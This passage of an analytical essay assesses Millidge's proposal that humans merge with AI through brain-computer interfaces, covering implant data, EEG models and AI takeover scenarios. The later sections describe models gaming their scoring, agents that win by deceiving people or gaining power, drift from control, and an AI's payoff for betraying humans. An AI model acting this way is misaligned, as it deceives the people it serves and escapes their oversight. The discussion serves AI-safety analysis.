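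The main question is whether any of this extra traffic would be useful for merging. Zheng and Meister think people are under an illusion when they feel that speech cannot keep up with their rich inner life. They predict that even with a Neuralink implant, Elon Musk would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and suggest he use a telephone instead. Jiang is less certain and says nobody has measured how fast the inner stream of plans and meanings runs. But Jiang also distinguishes what a device can record from what a person means to express. An implant might detect a word that someone considered and rejected, and the person would still need time to confirm what to send.

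This undermines Millidge's claim that bandwidth is the only fundamental bottleneck, at least if bandwidth means the capacity of the device. More electrodes would make decoding more accurate but wouldn't help a person decide faster what to think next.

### What implants can do

The best speech implants work on a different principle from the one Millidge describes. They record from areas that control the lips, tongue and jaw while a paralysed person tries to speak, turn the signals into speech sounds, and use a language model to choose likely words. In *A High-Performance Speech Neuroprosthesis* (2023), Willett and colleagues reported that one woman reached 62 words per minute with a vocabulary of 125,000 words, but the system got nearly one word in four wrong. A later implant with 256 electrodes, in a man with the paralysing disease ALS, used a vocabulary of the same size and was right 97.5%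 of the time. By the end of that study he was conversing at 32 words per minute, according to CBHD's *Brain-Computer Interface Technology’s Impact on Human Personhood, Identity, and Dignity*. That rate is under 3 bits per second by Zheng and Meister's way of counting.

Imagined speech is harder to decode. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz and colleagues, 2025) reports a test with four people, in which the best accuracy with the large vocabulary was 74%. The implant could also pick up some inner speech that participants had not been asked to produce, which is Jiang's problem of confirmation. One remedy the researchers tried was to switch decoding on only when the user thought of a password.

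Human trials were still small in 2025. Neuralink had implanted its device in 12 people by September. In November, American regulators allowed Paradromics to begin a trial of a speech implant, initially with two participants. Neuralink's first recipient has controlled a cursor at 8 bits per second, close to the rate of about 10 that the company's engineers reached with a mouse.

Writing into the nervous system works best where sensory signals enter it. Cochlear implants have restored some hearing to hundreds of thousands of people. Zheng and Meister called attempts to restore sight with electrodes in the eye "altogether unsuccessful", but a trial that Holz and colleagues published in 2025 had better results. They placed a small light-powered chip under the retinas of 38 people who had lost their central vision, and 26 of the 32 assessed after a year could see meaningfully better. Researchers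 have also stimulated a paralysed man's cortex to give him a sense of touch from a robotic arm, which helped him grasp objects faster. These devices deliver sensations for the brain to interpret, not concepts or skills.

### Tissue damage and "a few decades"

Adding electrodes can increase bandwidth, but each one that enters the brain can tear small blood vessels and cause scarring, which may weaken the signal over time. An electrode can pick out individual neurons up to about 100 micrometres away. By a rough estimate, full coverage would therefore need one thread of electrodes for every 200-micrometre-wide square of cortex, or 5 million threads for the cortex's roughly 200,000 square millimetres. Neuralink's device has 64 threads, and in its first recipient most of them slipped out of place within weeks.

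Thinner threads reduce the harm. One measuring 5 by 40 micrometres in cross-section takes up 0.5% of its square, while a rigid needle 80 micrometres wide takes up about 13%. Companies are also testing devices that sit on the surface of the brain or inside a blood vessel. These don't pierce the brain tissue but record a more blurred signal.

Millidge thought in 2023 that working BCI technology was feasible within a few decades. If that means restoring speech to people who have lost it, he was too cautious, since such implants already work for a few patients. Merging with AI would need far more capable implants. Stevenson and Kording calculated in 2011 that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. Starting from a thousand neurons, that trend would reach about 20,000 after 30 years and a million after 70. AI may well speed up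 the design of new devices, which would make the old trend a poor guide, but researchers will still have to monitor implants in people for years to learn whether they last.

### Millidge's own work on brain signals

At Zyphra, Millidge has worked on electroencephalography (EEG), the recording of brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. EEG is cheap and safe, but the skull blurs the signal so badly that each electrode picks up something like an average over a billion neurons. Warner and colleagues, including Millidge, released ZUNA, a model trained on EEG, in February 2026, partly to find out how much usable information the signal still contains. They hoped that a large model of this kind would either open a path to non-invasive BCIs or rule that path out.

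ZUNA is a model with 380 million weights that repairs incomplete recordings. Its developers trained it on about 2 million channel-hours of data from 208 public datasets, where a channel-hour is one hour of recording from one electrode. They blanked out some of the electrodes in five-second recordings and trained the model to reconstruct the missing signals from the rest. The model also receives each electrode's position on the head, so it can handle layouts that weren't in its training data and estimate the signal where there was no electrode.

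ZUNA1.1 followed in July. It accepts recordings of 0.5 to 30 seconds and was trained on about 3.5 million channel-hours. According to Zyphra's *ZUNA1.1* (2026), users had asked for a model that could handle problems in real recordings, such as a head movement that briefly spoils the signal from several electrodes.

The usual way to estimate a missing electrode's reading is spherical-spline interpolation, which fits a smooth surface to the readings around the head and takes the missing value from it. Warner, Mago and colleagues (2026), in *ZUNA1.1*, compared both models with this method on four datasets kept out of training. In the table, 0 is a perfect reconstruction and 1 is roughly what a flat line would score.

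| Dataset | Electrodes removed | ZUNA1.1 | ZUNA | Spline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep recordings | 20% | 0.342 | 0.422 | 0.328 |
| Sleep recordings | 90% | 0.745 | 0.845 | 1.443 |
| Berlin BCI | 20% | 0.602 | 0.573 | 0.762 |
| Berlin BCI | 90% | 1.486 | 1.135 | 2.718 |
| BCI2000 | 20% | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.385 |
| BCI2000 | 90% | 0.711 | 0.931 | 1.715 |
| Auditory attention | 20% | 0.890 | 0.764 | 0.970 |
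| Auditory attention | 90% | 0.836 | 0.846 | 1.608 |

When few electrodes are missing, the old method is sometimes as good or slightly better. When 90% are missing, both models beat it easily, though on the Berlin data even the better model did worse than a flat line would. The developers warn that ZUNA can produce plausible signals that never occurred, so doctors should not treat its output as a measurement.

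Neither model turns thoughts into text, and the work on ZUNA1.1 showed that better signal reconstruction does not necessarily bring that goal closer. With further training, the model became better at filling in signals, but its internal representations became less useful for recognising what the brain was doing. Between 400,000 and 575,000 training steps, accuracy on a two-way test using the signal that precedes a hand movement fell from 78% to 50%, which is chance. Tripling the model's size did not help. Warner and colleagues now suspect that they need a different training objective. They want a latent space for EEG that captures brain states well enough to connect to a pretrained language model, but they have not yet built one.

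## Whether merging would keep humans competitive and in control

Suppose engineers built such a connection, and a person could exchange embeddings with an AI model as easily as two models can. Whether this would keep humans competitive and in control depends on what they would face. In 2023, Millidge said they would face evolution in the literal sense.

### How AI systems could evolve

Evolution needs a population whose members vary, pass on their traits, and leave more or fewer descendants because of those traits. AI agents could meet these conditions without anyone planning it. For example, a company might run a thousand agents with slightly different instructions, tools and adapters, and each week replace the hundred that earn least with altered copies of the hundred that earn most. After a year, most of the agents would descend from a few good earners and would have inherited whatever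 made those earners successful, including habits the company never noticed.

In *BCIs and the ecosystem of modular minds*, Millidge compares AI systems to bacteria, which can acquire traits without inheriting them. Antibiotic resistance, for example, can pass from one species of bacteria to another. Similarly, if one lineage of AI systems develops a better way to search databases and another a better way to draft contracts, a third can acquire both without rediscovering either.

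Millidge admits that modularity makes AI populations more evolvable as well as easier to control. That makes sense, because useful changes accumulate faster if a part can change without breaking the rest. Software does have one defence that biology lacks, because a computer can check that a copied file is identical to the original, whereas bacterial DNA picks up copying errors. Variation among AI systems therefore has to come from people or agents who alter them, or from what the systems learn as they work.

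Millidge thinks competition could wear away good values, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose two AI populations would each double every month if they put all their resources into copying themselves. If one spends a tenth of its resources on helping people, and its growth rate falls by a tenth, the other will outnumber it by a factor of 2^(0.1t) after t months, or about 1,000 after 100 months. Millidge gives a version of this in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, where AIs that put everything into colonising space outrun friendlier ones that keep some resources for humans.

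The calculation assumes that helping people brings in no resources, which is untrue at present. Companies run more copies of the models that customers pay for, so selection favours models that people like to use. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that this won't protect people for long. He expects competitive pressure to push companies and armies to hand more and more decisions to whichever agents get results, including those that do so by deceiving people or gaining power.

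Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, explain how the protection could disappear. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well because these systems depended on people taking part. Machines that are more competitive than humans as workers, decision-makers, artists and even companions would end that dependence. Humans could then lose their influence gradually, without any AI system plotting to take it.

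Millidge thinks humans would lose an evolutionary contest with AI because they use more energy and take longer to reproduce. The point about energy is doubtful for now, since a human body runs on about 100 watts and a server with eight leading AI chips can draw 10,000, though it may serve many users at once. The difference in reproduction is real, and merging would not change it. A BCI might make a living person far more capable, but that person's children would still take about twenty years to grow up, while an AI system could copy itself in minutes. By the essay's own reasoning, merging could at best help humans win individual contests, and they would still have to stop AI systems from multiplying.

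### The monopoly on agency

In 2023, Millidge thought researchers might well learn to align a singleton, given enough time and attempts. But he doubted that one would emerge, so in his view the task falls to augmented humans acting together. He argues that humanity needs a monopoly on agency, just as a state needs a monopoly on force to survive.

He does not say how people would enforce it. They might allow only exact copies of approved systems, which would reduce variation, or license the computing power that copies need, which would limit reproduction. Neither measure obviously requires anyone to have a BCI. He expects "a constant battle against entropy" rather than complete success. Humanity might survive some wild agents if it could contain them, just as a state can survive some crime.

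Merging is supposed to help humans compete, but keeping a monopoly on agency requires them to cooperate, and skill at competing can conflict with skill at cooperating. If ten companies all wanted to avoid a world of wild agents, each would still earn more by giving its own agents a little more freedom than the others allowed. Making every director ten times as capable would leave that incentive in place and might strengthen it. The essay addresses this problem only with the hope, in a footnote, that BCIs would produce "supercoordinators".

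Better communication helps when people want to cooperate but can't work out how. When each side would gain by cheating, they also need to know whether the other side is keeping its word. Carl Shulman, a researcher who had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, suggested a way BCIs could help with this in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’* (March 2023), a month before Millidge's essay. He wrote that the leaders of the United States and China might use them to verify that each was telling the truth about a treaty on AI. This would help humans stay in control, provided nobody could fool the device. Only a few people would need to use BCIs, and the devices would only need to read brain activity.

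Widespread merging could create new conflicts. A commenter on Millidge's essay, who considered BCIs among the best bets for surviving advanced AI, worried about war between people "on the network" and those who had refused to join or couldn't get access. The commenter also thought a peaceful outcome was possible, with unconnected communities living somewhat like the Amish. Millidge expects enhanced descendants to compete with ordinary humans, so the augmented humans who were meant to restrain evolution would also need some restraint.

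### The spread of agents since 2023

The monopoly looked easier to keep when most AI systems only answered questions. Millidge wrote in 2023 that non-agentic models were fortunately straightforward to build and did not seem intrinsically dangerous, even at the level of GPT-4, which he considered superhuman in some respects. He thought such a model had little opportunity to develop hidden goals because it learns by predicting randomly chosen passages of text, and its predictions during training have no effect on the world.

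But he also saw that this situation was fragile, because turning a model into a basic agent takes "just an outer loop", a program that repeatedly asks the model what to do next and carries out the answer. This costs far less than training the model. Developers have since built agents on a large scale, and they also train models by reinforcement learning on tasks where actions do have effects, so his reason for expecting safety no longer applies to the leading systems. In *Preliminary Thoughts on Reward Hacking*, posted in April 2025, Millidge himself wrote that leading models were reportedly starting to exploit flaws in how their work was scored, especially in coding, and suggested that the era of easily aligned models trained only on prediction was passing.

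An agent that exploits flaws in its scoring is still some way from being a wild agent. But the monopoly Millidge describes also requires people to closely control the agents they run, and an agent that scores well without doing what its developer wanted is not fully under control.

### Could a merged person keep up?

The main objection in the LessWrong discussion was AI's speed. The reader who expected AI to think 20 to 100 times faster than humans argued that a single lapse of a couple of years, anywhere in the world, would be enough for humans to lose their monopoly on agency. Even without a lapse, humans could fall behind if faster AI hardware arrived before a faster substitute for the brain. In response to the objection that AI should be compared with humanity's whole research effort, the reader said that perhaps only 100,000 to a million people matter for scientific progress, and that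 running that many AI researchers at once seemed quite feasible.

Joining a fast system to a slow brain gives a mixture whose speed depends mostly on the slow part. If a share f of a task must pass through the brain at normal speed, and an AI does the rest s times faster, the whole task goes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s).

If f is 5%, S cannot exceed 20, however fast the AI becomes. The table shows how much faster the merged person would be than an unaided person.

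| Share of the task done by the brain | AI 20 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 5% | 10.3 | 16.8 | 19.6 |
| 1% | 16.8 | 50.3 | 91.0 |

If an independent AI thinks 100 times faster than a human, a human-AI merger in which the human does 5% of the work would be about six times slower than that AI. To reach even half the AI's speed, the human could do only about 1% of the work.

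A BCI with more bandwidth would shorten only the time people spend reading and typing. If a decision takes ten minutes of reading and typing and fifty minutes of thought, a perfect connection would save ten minutes. Shulman made the same objection in the discussion under *We have to Upgrade*, saying the bottleneck seemed to be "human thinking speeds, not communication bandwidth". He also doubted that BCIs could greatly enhance adults, since much of the variation in people's cognitive abilities comes from early brain development. A commenter on Millidge's essay found it darkly funny that a BCI might supply vast new senses and endless ideas without curing the trouble many people have acting on them.

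The formula applies only when the AI has to wait for the person. A company's agents can keep working while its board considers a decision, and humans might likewise set goals and review results without slowing every step. This would preserve much of the AI's speed, but it resembles ordinary supervision more than merging, and people already do it through screens.

### Who would control a merged mind?

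Another reader asked whether AI systems would hack a hive mind of connected humans. The reader questioned why brains would control AI better through direct connections than through keyboards, since influence would flow both ways and people might be unable to tell whether they were directing the system or it was directing them. The commenter who had called BCIs among the best bets replied that clever distributed design might reduce the risk, but that this hope "might be an illusion".

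The danger depends on whether the device only reads from the brain or also writes to it. A person can read a message on a screen and decide not to believe it. A device that writes into the brain deeply enough to transfer knowledge might also be able to produce the feeling that something is true, and the person would have no independent way to check. An implant that only reads is safer, although the language model in a speech implant could still produce a fluent sentence that the user never meant to say. Millidge's plan needs both reading and writing, and the richer the connection, the greater the danger to the user.

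People could also lose control without any attack. One commenter asked how a person could keep any agency after merging with a much smarter and faster mind that made better decisions 90% of the time. If people can't recognise the other 10%, nine out of ten of their overrides will make matters worse, and those who always defer will outcompete those who think for themselves.

A reply in the same discussion proposed that the brain could combine everything into a coherent view of the situation, while most learning took place in external modules. This might preserve agency if the person still chose the aims, just as people defer to doctors about treatment but still decide what kind of life they want. But it works only if the system does not change those aims, which brings back the problem of write access. Another commenter accepted the loss and argued that people who had become like social insects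 would still retain more humanity than people who were extinct or existed only as software.

### Emulation, and whether BCIs would come in time

Whole-brain emulation, running a detailed copy of a person's brain on a computer, would remove the biological brain, which is the slow part of a merged human-AI system. The commenter who asked why people who download skills would not replace the whole brain considered emulation the obvious next step. An emulated person could in principle run faster on faster hardware and make copies without waiting twenty years for a new person to grow up.

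BCIs could still be useful if they arrived decades before emulation, and some people would not accept a copy as a continuation of themselves. Emulation also reproduces the problem that the monopoly on agency was supposed to solve, since emulated people could multiply, vary and compete just as AI agents could. Shulman also noted that researchers who understood parts of the brain well enough to work towards emulation might use that knowledge to build a brain-inspired AI before they could copy any particular mind.

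Timing is an even greater problem for BCIs. Millidge expected working technology within a few decades, while some forecasters now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. A commenter under *Biological superintelligence a solution to AI safety* said the general consensus was that neither mind uploading nor good enough BCIs would arrive before artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, though the commenter had no citations to hand. Testing times give some support to this view, because a change to an AI model takes hours or days to test, while an implant takes years. Powerful AI could shorten the design work and perhaps much of the testing, but only after it has been developed.

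This leaves a period before capable BCIs arrive in which ordinary humans must keep control using existing computers and laws. If they lose control during that period, BCIs will come too late to help. Keeping it would show that merging was not necessary for control, at least for a while. The best remaining case for merging is that such control might be temporary, and that humans could use the time to improve themselves before they lost it.

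### Millidge's changing views

Millidge returned to these questions with different emphases in *Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad*, published on 23 November 2025. It begins with the usual account of AIs slowly automating jobs and taking over the economy, which people discussing alignment generally treat as one of the default bad outcomes. Even the title is a change in tone from 2023, when he described the same process as leading to humanity's obsolescence.

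A week later, in *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment*, Millidge considered a plan to breed or engineer extremely intelligent humans who would then solve the alignment problem. He estimated that the technology would take 15 to 30 years to deploy widely, and the children another 20 to grow up. He also thought these people would be harder to align than AI, because humans have selfish drives and can scheme, and power tends to corrupt them. Developers can also copy an AI, return it to an earlier state, control what it learns and inspect its internal states without it noticing, none of which is possible with a person.

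The post concerns genetic enhancement, and only part of it applies to BCIs. A merged adult would have a known character and history, so nobody would have to wait twenty years to see how they turned out. Millidge says monitoring thoughts is nearly impossible now, but a BCI good enough for merging would make it much easier. His point about power still applies fully to someone whom a BCI has made far more capable than everyone else. This is awkward for the 2023 essay, which relied on augmented humans to protect everyone's future and gave no reason to trust them. The post also supports the objection about emulation, because Millidge says neuroscience advanced enough to monitor, save and edit brains freely would also make uploading possible.

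On 3 December 2025, in a talk at the Post-AGI workshop in San Diego, Millidge questioned the idea that competition must destroy everything people value. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean with few obvious niches, yet no single kind has displaced all the others. When one species becomes common, others gain by specialising against it, so its advantage shrinks. He thinks human values came from competition too. Groups whose members cooperate beat people who fight alone, so evolution favoured affection, friendship and anger at cheats. Societies later turned these drives into ideas such as duty and justice. In 2023 he had wanted to stop evolution because it would warp values, but by the time of the talk he hoped that, in the right conditions, it might produce values humans would recognise.

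Those conditions are demanding. Agents need roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain any one of them, and most of their dealings must offer gains to both sides. They must be able to remember past behaviour, communicate, and detect and punish cheating. Their computing power must also be limited, because a being that could calculate the best moment to betray someone would have no need for a rule against betrayal. Millidge acknowledges that AI systems might violate several of these conditions. For instance, they might differ enormously in power, or merge with one another until it no longer made sense to count separate agents.

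He finds merging the most intriguing possibility. Empires stop growing partly because generals rebel and officials keep the taxes, but an AI could send out exact copies of itself and stay in constant contact with them. Such systems might join into "super-minds", much as single cells once joined into animals. Their members could specialise, as liver cells do, but some might start reproducing for their own benefit, which he calls "mind cancer". Alignment would then work like the body's defences against tumours. He allows that a super-mind might end up as a singleton after all, though its values would have to appeal to the minds that joined it.

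He admitted that he had no good answers for the nearer future. He suggested making as many AIs as possible reasonably well aligned, so that they would band together against the few that were not. Unlike a monopoly on agency, this would allow a large population of independent agents and aim to influence its average character. He also still wanted better BCIs, so that humans could join this society of minds instead of being left out of it and limited to slow speech.

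Critics can accept his whole account of cooperation and reply that it need not include humans. Suppose an AI gains 3 units in each round of trade with a person. It could instead seize 5 once, after which the person would refuse to deal with it and it would earn 1 per round elsewhere. If δ is the chance that there will be another round, honest trade pays when

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

If the person's contribution falls until trade is worth only 1.2, the threshold rises to 0.95. Once trade is worth no more than the alternative, no value of δ below 1 makes honesty worthwhile. The AIs could keep trading honestly with one another because they would still have plenty to offer. Kulveit and colleagues' argument about institutions is also based on the idea that others have treated people well partly because they needed them.

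Millidge proposes integrating humans through BCIs to give them something to offer and a way to take part. But this might not give them much influence. He mentions that merging minds could combine their goals in a weighted sum, with more weight for the more powerful ones. A human who joined late and contributed little would then have very little say in what the super-mind did.
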